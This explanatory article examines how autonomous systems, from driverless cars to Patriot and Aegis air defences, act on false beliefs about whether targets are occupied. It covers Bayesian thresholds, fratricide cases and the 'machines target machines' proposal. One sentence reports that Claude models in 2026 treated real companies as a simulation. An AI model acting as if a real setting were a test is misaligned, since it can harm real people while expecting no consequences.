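# How autonomous systems act on false beliefs about who or what is around them

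## What it means for a machine to be wrong about who is there

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses some of its own actions without waiting for a person to approve each one. Examples include air-defence batteries that can fire by themselves, driverless cars and AI agents (programs in which a language model operates other software). Such a system acts on an internal picture of its surroundings, which it assembles from sensor readings, maps, messages or text. That picture can be wrong about people. It can omit a pedestrian or show a crewed aircraft as a missile, and the system can then kill someone while following its instructions exactly. Research on the problem draws on accident investigation, the engineering of perception software, statistics and decision theory.

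Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, calls an autonomous system's internal world model its belief, because the system bases its actions on it. The word does not imply consciousness. A car's belief that the lane is empty is a set of numbers in memory, and it is false if somebody is standing in the lane, even if the sensor data made it reasonable. The most important belief is whether a thing is occupied, meaning that harm to it would harm people. A vehicle with people aboard is occupied, and so is a company's computer network, although nobody is inside it.

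### From sensor to action

A woman is cycling ahead of a driverless car at dusk. In a single scan, the car's lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gets a handful of points back from her and her bicycle, and these may be too few to tell the two apart. *SemanticKITTI* (2019), a collection of labelled lidar scans, has no separate class for riders for this reason. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes cruder sensing failures, such as blind regions, which the sensors cannot see because of where they sit on the car, and latency, where an overloaded processor delivers the picture after the cyclist has moved on.

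In the next step, detection, software groups the points and decides whether they form an object. Classification then gives the object a label from a class list, the fixed set of kinds that the system can recognise. The label matters a great deal for the cyclist, because "bicyclist" means a person, while "bicycle" may mean a parked bicycle with no rider. If the classifier passes on only its best label, later stages of the system can't tell whether it was 60% or 99.9% confident in "bicycle".

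The tracker joins detections from successive moments into a track, a running record of an object's position, speed and presumed type. The track keeps the cyclist on record when the detector misses her for a few moments, but it ends if the misses continue. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped car. The tracker drops the stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and given the physics of the approach, another five misses lead to a crash.

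Prediction extends the track into the future, so it carries forward any earlier errors. According to *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021), an error of about 3 metres per second in speed is roughly the difference between a standing pedestrian and a moving one, and it can also put the object in the wrong class if the classifier uses speed as a clue. Labels also affect predicted paths. Before one fatal crash of a self-driving car, the software's label for a pedestrian kept changing, and so did the predicted path, according to *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025).

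Prediction can also go wrong by itself. In December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix came up behind a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. The robotaxi hit the pickup, and several minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit it too. Nobody was hurt. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, attributes the collisions to a wrong forecast of how the towed pickup would move.

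In the last step, the planner chooses whether to brake, steer or carry on. An earlier error can hurt the cyclist only by changing what the planner does.

### Four ways to be wrong

The plainest error is a miss. The cyclist never becomes an object, and the planner treats her part of the road as free.

In a misclassification, the system detects a real object but labels it wrongly. This may be harmless when a car confuses a bicycle with a bicyclist, since it should avoid both. It is dangerous in a weapon that is allowed to fire at missiles but must spare aircraft, because the weapon could fire on an aircraft it has labeled a missile.

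A system can also be wrong about something because the dataset it was trained on has no class for it. *Adaptive Augmentation-Aware Latent Learning for Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (2026) uses a list of 19 classes, among them road, car, person and pole. Traffic cones are coded "ignore", which normally means that training and scoring skip those points. On the road, the software still has to give a cone one of the 19 labels, perhaps "pole". *DrivIng* (2026), a driving dataset, began with 12 categories, merged them into nine, and then dropped animals because there were too few examples. That is reasonable when the aim is a benchmark score, but a detector trained on the result has no "animal" class.

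Some class lists, such as *SemanticKITTI*'s, include fallback classes like "other-vehicle" or "other-object". These let a system register that something is there but don't help much in identifying it. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) observes that researchers typically treat rare kinds of object as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, without distinguishing among them. A mattress in the road and a person in a carnival costume could end up in the same category. It is hard to tell from research datasets whether the class lists in commercial cars have the same gaps.

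The remaining error concerns the setting as a whole. A system may label and locate every object correctly but still mistake the real world for a test, as Claude models did in 2026 when they treated real companies as part of a simulation. Lists of driving failures tend to omit this error. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) sorts failures into misdetections (a wrong size, direction, speed or traffic-light state), missed obstacles, ghost obstacles (detected but not there), and errors in the car's position on the map. A car that mistook a public street for a test track would make none of these errors. A system that wrongly places itself in a simulation is wrong about every occupied object at once, rather than the 2% a classifier might get wrong, and a better camera would not correct the mistake.

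### How sure is sure enough

No system is ever certain, so it needs a rule for acting under doubt. Suppose that acting on an unoccupied object gains 1, acting on an occupied one costs 1,000, and holding back gains and costs nothing. Write p for the probability that the object is occupied. The average result of acting is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001p

and this is above zero only when p is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. In general, with a gain g and a cost c, the limit is g/(g + c). The 1,000 is only an illustration, and with a cost of a million the limit would be about one in a million. What the rule rejects is the habit of acting on the likeliest answer. A system that is 99% sure an object is empty is still looking at ten times too much risk.

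To find p, the system has to combine two things. The prior is the probability of occupation before it examines this particular object, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Suppose a classifier returns "unoccupied" for 95% of unoccupied objects and for 2% of occupied ones. That looks like a good classifier. Here is what happens when it meets 10,000 objects in two different places:

| | 1% occupied | 5% occupied |
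|---|---|---|
| Occupied objects | 100 | 500 |
| Occupied, but labelled "unoccupied" | 2 | 10 |
| Unoccupied objects | 9,900 | 9,500 |
| Unoccupied and labelled "unoccupied" | 9,405 | 9,025 |
| Posterior after the label "unoccupied" | 2 in 9,407, about 0.02% | 10 in 9,035, about 0.11% |
| Total result of acting on every such label | +7,405 | −975 |
| Right decision | act | hold |

The two columns differ only in the prior, and the decision flips when the prior passes about 4.5%. So a system that uses a prior of 1% in a place where 5% of objects are occupied will act every time the classifier outputs "unoccupied", when it should hold back. Retesting the classifier would not expose the problem, because the 95% and 2% figures are still correct.

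American Patriot batteries shot down crewed aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war. They had deployed in expectation of heavy missile attack, but Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days.

If a model gives a possibility a prior probability of exactly zero, no evidence can raise it. A misspecified model has this problem because its set of possible worlds leaves out the true one.

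The rule also assumes that the system's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in 2,000 of the objects it gives a 0.05% chance of being occupied are in fact occupied. If the real figure is one in 200, the system still acts, and each action loses about 4 on average. Checking calibration takes a lot of data because the limit is so low. To be 95% confident that the true rate is under 0.1%, a tester needs roughly 3,000 independent cases with no occupied object among them. Good calibration in one place also does not carry over to another. A system tuned where 1% of objects are occupied will, in a place where more are occupied, still report 0.02% when the correct figure is 0.11%.

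The same arithmetic sets a strict standard when a system may be wrong about whether its setting is real. Suppose every target is occupied if the world is real, and none is occupied if it is a simulation. Then the system may act only if it is more than 99.9% sure it is in a simulation.

The example favors caution too much by assuming that holding back does no harm. A battery that holds fire against a real missile may lose its own crew. If we assign a loss of 50 to holding back from an unoccupied target, the limit rises from 0.1% to about 4.9%, and an "unoccupied" result from the classifier is enough to justify acting in both columns of the table. Cars face a milder version of this problem. Rakow points out that a car that does not know whether the road ahead is slippery has to keep driving, since it cannot and should not stop on the spot.

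### Wrong beliefs, wrong goals and careless errors

A harmful action comes from a false belief if the system would have acted differently had a true belief replaced the false one. If it would have done the same thing, the fault lies in its goals or in how it weighs them.

Waymo's recalls in 2026 involved both failures to recognise a hazard and wrong responses to a hazard the car had detected. Its cars had driven at speed into construction zones on freeways. The company's notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes this to a failure to recognise the zone "and/or" a misplaced priority on avoiding other hazards. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* describes the 13 events, in which nobody was hurt. In Phoenix, six cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. In San Francisco, seven cars drove between the cones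 of a lane closure because they gave too much weight to avoiding something else. Better recognition would address the Phoenix events but might do little for those in San Francisco. A recall over flooding is a clearer example of a wrong response to a hazard the car had detected. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo cars on faster roads might detect a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross and slow down, but not stop.

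In May 2024, a Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole, a case that falls awkwardly between the two. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists, as one of the conditions for such a crash, that the perception system had given the pole a "low damage score". If that score estimates how much harm contact would do, which seems the natural reading, then the car was wrong about the harm and not about whether anything was there, so the error in the rule was that the 1,000 was too small, while p was fine.

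False beliefs also differ in how blameworthy they are. In the left-hand column of the table, a system that does everything right still acts on two occupied objects. Those errors are reasonable because the evidence was misleading and the system could not have used it better. The errors in the right-hand column are careless if somebody could have counted the occupied objects beforehand and nobody did, and the people who chose the prior are then the careless ones. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, place this judgement at the design stage. They say designers should specify which facts the system must perceive and how much uncertainty is acceptable in each driving situation, considering both the crash risk from a wrong perceptual decision and whether that risk is reasonable.

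By that standard, the first Waymo car's collision with the towed pickup is fairly excusable, because the towing arrangement was very rare. The second car's collision is less excusable, at least if one judges the fleet rather than the single car, because the first had already shown that something was wrong with the forecast.

### False beliefs that change nothing

A system that puts a probability at 0.02% when the evidence supports 0.05% has a false belief but still acts as it should, and many errors are like this. In Rakow's example, a car approaching a crossing has to slow down if people want to cross, whatever the colour of their shirts and however many they are. Their number does matter when the car decides whether a detour would be quicker than waiting for them to pass. The effect of an error can also depend on distance. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for perception software,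 treats failing to detect a vehicle as possibly hazardous when the vehicle is close and possibly benign when it is far away. An error can even favour the right choice. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) describes a car near a traffic cone that has a one-in-three chance of getting past unharmed. Braking hard is correct, but noisy perception makes the collision look almost certain, so the car brakes with more confidence than the facts justify.

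In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common harmless errors are. They ran three perception systems on two large sets of recorded drives, then estimated how hard the car would have had to brake to avoid each missed object and how much each phantom object would have slowed it. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical event. One phantom object lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 26 km/h.

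The share of errors that matter may be smaller still, because the filter ignored lanes, and roughly 90% of the missed cars that scored as critical in one dataset were off the car's path. But no planner controlled a car in these tests, so they don't show what a car would have done, and Kaul and colleagues offer the scores for screening, not as proof of safety. The effect of an error also depends on location and speed. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) finds, in a traffic model, that a given rate of perception failure does more damage on open road than at intersections when the car is going fast, and the reverse when it is going slowly.

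A more direct approach is to score an error by its effect on the decision. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) does this with regret, which is roughly how much worse the chosen action is than the one the system should have taken. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers that describe the world matter for this task, and the other six describe distractions, such as a wandering object. The researchers put errors of nearly the same total size in different parts of the agent's model of the world. The agent succeeded 97% of the time when the errors were in the distractions, but only 37% of the time when most of the error was in the numbers that mattered.

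Across 55 models, success correlated only weakly with total error (a rank correlation of −0.25) but strongly with error on the relevant facts (−0.84). When the task changed so that a previously meaningless colour marked which of two goals was safe, the ranking of the models reversed. This analysis requires knowing in advance which facts matter, which Wang and colleagues knew because they had built the grid world. They also tried to estimate relevance from a learned model, as an engineer with a real system would have to, and report a negative result.

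## Crewed aircraft shot down as missiles or drones

In air defence, a wrong label can lead to a launch within a minute. The best-documented cases come from the Iraq war of 2003, when American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing all three people aboard. Patriot is a ground-based system with a radar, launchers and a control station. The computers' conclusions appear as icons on a screen in the control station, according to MIT Technology Review.

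The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, reviewed how the batteries performed. The batteries' job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. In effect, a rule already limited the batteries to uncrewed targets. It didn't protect the two aircraft, because the system had classified both as missiles.

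### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It was following the published speeds and heights for the return. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises an RAF board of inquiry's findings on the next few minutes.

The Patriot computer recognised hostile missiles partly by how they moved through the air. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many models available worldwide. The Tornado's path met those criteria when it began its descent, and the battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery's crew. The crew sent the aircraft an electronic query, got no reply, and fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

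The query is part of a system called IFF ("identification friend or foe"), in which a ground station sends a coded signal and a transponder on the aircraft answers it. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's IFF also had a fault. Ground crew had tested its Mode 4 before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the entire mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. The navigator had checked the IFF switches at the right times, so the crew had no reason to doubt that their aircraft was identifying itself. There was a procedure for flying home with a failed IFF, but the crew could have used it only if they had known about the failure.

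The soldiers in the battery had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a nearby battery and saw less of the surrounding air traffic. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew was largely cut off from its headquarters, not that the system ran without them.

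If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The board named eight contributory factors. It thought the classification criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq, and concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. It did not accuse the crew of breaking any rule. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery misidentified the aircraft while following its self-defence rules of engagement.

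In early April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 whose pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). Much less is public about this loss. The Defense Science Board states that the system classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, so the F/A-18 must have been the one classified as a ballistic missile. The board's full report is classified, and its public summary doesn't explain how the system made that error. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) gives part of the background. For 12 years the Army had trained Patriot's tactical control officers to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had atrophied.

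In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes Patriot's modes. In automatic engagement mode, the system fires at anything that meets its criteria unless a person stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks the threats, and a person has to give the order to fire. Army guidance from 2002 made the automatic mode the default, but the paper reports that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The British account of the Tornado fits that description, since the computer misclassified the aircraft and the crew launched the missile. It is less certain what the computer and the crew each did in the F/A-18 case.

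### Why a very low error rate was not low enough

The Defense Science Board counted 60 Patriot fire units, as well as the 41,000 coalition flights already mentioned. If every unit had observed every flight once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations of friendly aircraft. Many units were out of range of many flights, but a radar also observes the same aircraft more than once, and the board puts the number of possible observations "in the millions".

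Take a round million. If the system wrongly engages a friendly aircraft in one observation out of 100,000, the expected number of false engagements is

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

Over the same 30 days the batteries engaged nine real ballistic missiles. The table shows what different error rates would have meant.

| False engagements per observation | Expected number in a million observations | Share of all engagements, given nine real missiles |
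|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 92% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 53% |
| 1 in 500,000 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 1% |

The third row matches what happened. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports that 18% of Patriot engagements in the war were fratricides (attacks on one's own side), and calls that rate unacceptable. Two aircraft out of eleven engagements, with missiles making up the other nine, gives the same figure. So a system could be right about friendly aircraft 499,999 times out of 500,000 and still direct nearly one in five of its engagements at them, because by the board's estimate there were about 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile.

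The calculation of expected losses holds even though the observations were certainly not independent. Sixty observations of a Tornado with a dead transponder all share the same fault, so they aren't sixty independent chances to identify it correctly. In testing, a million observations of aircraft with working transponders would therefore show very little about the rare aircraft without one.

Suppose, for illustration, that one aircraft in 100 fails to answer IFF, and that one in 1,000 observations of such an aircraft matches a missile's flight profile. Together these give the one-in-100,000 error rate, and halving either one would halve the losses. The board says that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. It wanted the military to repair Mode 4 and to set up safe return corridors, which help pilots whose transponders have failed when a better classifier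 may not.

Soon after the shootdowns, Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, made an argument from the base rate. He told reporters for the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that there was never a reason to fire at an airplane, because Iraq's air force was grounded. He was right about airplanes, but the Tornado's crew died because the computer had classified their aircraft as a missile. To prevent that, the computer would have had to use the low base rate earlier, when it was choosing between "missile" and "aircraft". The article also called a broken transponder an unlikely explanation because there had been three separate incidents, but it turned out to be all or much of the explanation for the Tornado.

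The automatic design's results against missiles count in its favour. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. Commanders had worried about chemical warheads. The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success and accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. It criticised the Army for using such a system in a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft. It expected later wars to be harder because missiles and aircraft would have to be dealt with at the same time.

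### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The US Navy met those conditions in the Red Sea. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F approaching the carrier Harry S. Truman to land. Both crew members ejected and survived. The Navy published its investigation a year later. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had identified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile like those Houthi forces in Yemen had fired at the carrier and its escorts during the attack. The Gettysburg also fired at a second F/A-18, whose crew watched the missile pass one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

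Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had degraded over the preceding weeks and went down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Gettysburg's IFF equipment had intermittent faults, such as displaying stale information. The ship had reduced its main radar's coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

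The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch had changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know the IFF was out. Observers on the ship also thought that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Anyone who believed that the IFF was working and that every friendly aircraft had landed had a decent argument for firing. Any friendly aircraft still in the air would have shown up as friendly, so an unknown object heading towards the carrier during a missile attack was probably a missile. The prior probability that an unknown object was hostile was also far higher than in Iraq, since Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023. But both beliefs were false. Air Force Times quotes the investigators as describing an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

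The crew could have checked either belief. The obvious step was to ask the Truman whether any of its jets were still in the air. Inspecting the IFF equipment, or getting a proper handover from the previous watch, should have exposed the other mistake. According to The Washington Times, the investigators found "multiple data points" that should have shown the contacts to be friendly. Senior officers told reporters that key members of the crew had skipped steps that would have prevented the shot.

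The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident, and it took no part in planning that day's strikes, although it was responsible for the group's air defence. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, cohesion and, on the cruiser, "forceful backup", which presumably means that nobody challenged the captain's understanding of events hard enough.

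A person made the decision to fire. The investigators judged it wrong given all the information available to the captain, and the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* quotes them calling it "neither reasonable nor prudent". Software also contributed. A Navy officer said that an IFF fault in Aegis, the combat system that links the ship's sensors and weapons, affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. In the Tornado case, Patriot's computer produced a specific wrong identification and the crew accepted it, whereas on the Gettysburg the two jets showed up as "unknown" and people wrongly concluded that they were a threat.

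The ship fired both missiles within about a minute. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and the carrier group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. The ship had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

### Kuwait, March 2026, and some weaker reports

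On the morning of 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said the same day that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Its statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), said the cause was under investigation.

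Later reporting points to a pilot rather than the ground battery, perhaps an automated one, that "air defences" suggests. Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* attributed the shootdown to at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* describes a single aircraft that may have launched three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* reports that the engagement took place within visual range, which makes a simple mix-up harder to understand. Central Command declined to discuss the suspected role of Kuwaiti planes with Air & Space Forces Magazine while the investigation was open.

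The Congressional Research Service, which prepares studies for the US Congress, has since listed all three jets as lost to friendly fire, according to Valduga (2026), *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*. That settles which side shot them down but not why, and no official explanation of what the Kuwaiti pilot believed, if it was a pilot, appears to have followed. The case therefore can't count as evidence about automation. If the press reports are right, a person at close range made the same kind of mistake three times in a row.

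More recently, an American F-16 went down near Iran on 4 December 2026. The cause is even less settled, but Gordon (2026) reports in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* that another US fighter is believed to have hit it.

The evidence is weakest for reports from the war in Ukraine that Russian air defences have shot down Russian crewed aircraft after taking them for drones. Such mistakes are plausible, since air-defence crews who expect drones every night are likely to assume that an aircraft is one. But the reports come mostly from military bloggers and from the Ukrainian side, which has an interest in promoting them. Confirming such a mistake requires knowing what the crew saw on their screen, and Russia has not published an inquiry comparable to the RAF's. Even where the wreckage makes friendly fire likely, the claim that the crew mistook the aircraft for a drone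 is usually a guess.

### When the system lets the weapon through

The opposite error is to treat an attacker as a friend. On 28 January 2024, a drone hit Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, and killed three American soldiers. Early reports, citing US officials, said the defenders had confused it with an American drone due back at about the same time. Within days, a preliminary military assessment suggested that they had not detected the drone at all, possibly because it flew too low. Better identification would have helped only if the defenders had detected the drone and misclassified it.

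A drone attack at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March 2026 involved a miss of this kind. Radar did not detect the drone, no alarm sounded, and six American soldiers died, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). The Army's investigators said "every effort was made" to prevent casualties, and ABC News' *Army investigation into deadly Kuwait attack stops short of assigning blame* (2026) reports that they recommended no discipline.

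When a system does detect the object, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Firing at everything that fails to answer IFF lets fewer attackers through but kills more friends with broken transponders. Waiting for positive proof of hostility has the opposite effect. The right balance depends on how much harm each error would do, as in the threshold for acting described earlier. A recent attack can also make a crew more likely to fire. The Kuwaiti shootdown of the F-15Es came the morning after the Port Shuaiba strike, though any connection between them is a guess. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark, and a year later the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in the same conflict.

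### Whether a person in the loop corrects the error

A common proposal is to have a person approve every shot. Paul Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls this "a natural fail-safe". He distinguishes three kinds of weapons. Some wait for a person's approval (a human "in the loop"), some act unless a supervisor stops them ("on the loop"), and some can't be stopped by anyone in time ("out of the loop"). He grants that people make mistakes too, but he worries mainly about the size of a failure, because a weapon without a human in the loop could go on attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

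Suppose, as before, that the machine proposes ten false engagements in a million observations, and that the operator rejects a fraction h of them. Then 10 × (1 − h) go ahead, which is one if the operator catches nine in ten. If the operator approves whatever is on the screen, all ten go ahead, and the officially semi-automatic system makes as many false engagements as a fully automatic one would.

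The main reason to expect a low h is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong instruction or recommendation. They class the Patriot shootdowns as errors of commission. They blame the Army more than the individual soldiers, because its guidance favoured the automatic mode and its training relied on rote drills.

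Bias may not be the whole explanation. Even a sceptical operator needs information that the computer lacks. Patriot already counted a missing IFF reply as one sign of a missile, so when the crew queried the Tornado and got no reply, they learned nothing new, although it must have felt like confirmation. Better communications would have given them new information, and the British board thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly.

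Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. The two systems have comparable automatic functions, and both can fire without human input. The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. The Navy also taught them to distrust the equipment. A 1991 training manual warned that IFF might be malfunctioning and advised having as many air units as possible look at a contact that didn't answer. But if time was short, the crew had to assume that the contact was an enemy.

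Keeping people in the loop has also failed. In 1988, while fighting Iranian vessels, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* came out in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg fired on friendly jets, and that incident makes the contrast less clear. The cruiser had Aegis, and a captain made the decision. Yet its sailors assumed that their IFF worked and treated the lack of a signal from it as meaningful, which looks a lot like an error of omission. A doctrine of distrust doesn't help much when nobody on watch knows which equipment is unreliable.

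None of these cases shows how often people catch such errors. When an operator looks at a false missile track and decides to wait, the aircraft lands and usually nobody writes a report, so accident investigations cover only the failures. Patriot crews may have rejected many false tracks during those 41,000 flights. The cases do show that human approval alone is not enough. The evidence is mixed on Scharre's narrower point about limiting the damage. The Gettysburg did not fire at the third jet it had targeted, but it had already fired at two, and over Kuwait one pilot may have shot down three aircraft.

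After the Tornado inquiry, the Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, along with the changes to software, displays and training that this would require. The head of RAF Strike Command made two simpler recommendations, that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off and that engineers modify the Tornado so that the cockpit warning came on for every kind of IFF failure. With either measure in place, the Tornado's crew would probably have learned of the fault well before a Patriot crew had to identify the aircraft within one minute.

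## The proposal that machines should target only machines

In the mid-2000s Canning, an engineer at a US Navy weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, proposed a rule to limit what armed robots attack on their own. In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, he wrote "Let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". The robots would find and destroy enemy weapons without human approval. If the target was a person, such as an enemy commander, a human operator would take control and decide whether to fire.

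The idea followed talks with lawyers. Canning (2009), in *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!*, recalls a meeting the centre held in September 2003, six months after a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado. The centre invited Navy and Pentagon lawyers to discuss machines that could decide for themselves when to shoot. According to *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems* (Canning and Dabringer, 2010), the Navy's lawyers were going to insist on a human operator for any robot designed to target people, but they might let a robot fire by itself if it targeted the enemy's "bow" or "arrow" and not the "archer".

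Another reason for the proposal was to save manpower. A robot that needs its own operator saves little, and Canning thought that fully autonomous armed systems could not come into wide use unless they targeted weapons instead of people.

### Why weapons make better targets than people

Under this rule, the robot can do its job without killing anyone. Canning liked to describe a "dream machine" that walks up to a soldier, takes away his rifle, saws it in half and tells him to have a nice day. The law of war often lets a soldier aim at either an enemy fighter or his gun, and a military lawyer whom Canning quotes says there is legally no difference. Canning deliberately chose to target only the weapon. His robot would announce that it was about to destroy the weapon, so that the enemy could drop it and live.

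Weapons are also easier to recognise than combatants, because they have physical properties that sensors can measure. The CAPTOR, an American naval mine in service from 1979 to 2000, detected submarines by their sound and did not attack surface ships. A radar can measure the speed of a ballistic missile, and very little else flies that fast. An insurgent and a civilian, however, may wear the same clothes, and the difference between them is often their intent, which a camera cannot measure.

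The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed the main alternative at the time, a software module for robots that would apply the rules of engagement to human targets, perhaps more reliably than a soldier does. Canning and Dabringer object that nobody could know when the software was free of bugs. They also doubt that such a robot would pass a legal review, since telling insurgents from civilians is hard even for troops.

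Canning could point to weapons that the US military had already fielded: the CAPTOR mine, an anti-ship Tomahawk missile, the Phalanx gun that defends ships against cruise missiles, the Aegis combat system in an automatic mode, and Patriot. Patriot is an awkward example because it had already shot down crewed aircraft after classifying them as missiles, which Canning's proposal would allow it to attack. Canning's briefing explains why a system facing missiles that cover a mile every second has to react automatically, but it doesn't mention those aircraft.

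Canning and Dabringer also draw on the law of landmines. Many countries have banned anti-personnel mines, which can't distinguish a soldier from a child, while anti-tank mines remain legal because they target things. The same comparison also shows a weakness in the proposal. An anti-tank mine typically reacts to weight or to a mass of metal, so it will destroy a bus as readily as a tank, and classifying its target as a thing doesn't protect the passengers.

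### Machines with people inside

The proposal would let machines attack crewed vehicles, although The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* (2007) summed it up as "Droid-on-droid mayhem OK'd", which suggests only uncrewed targets. Canning and Dabringer distinguish weapons that the enemy carries, such as rifles, from those he rides in, such as tanks or warships, and the robot may attack either. They would rather disable a vehicle than destroy it, for example by hitting a ship's steering or putting a hole through a tank's gun barrel. But the crew are lawful targets, and Canning and Dabringer accept that some may die. CAPTOR and the anti-ship Tomahawk were built to attack vessels with crews.

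The slogan therefore covers two rules. Canning's rule lets a robot attack any enemy weapon, whether or not somebody is inside. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a stricter rule, which would let a robot attack only uninhabited machines. The stricter rule comes much closer to guaranteeing that no human will die, but the system must be able to tell whether anyone is aboard a vehicle.

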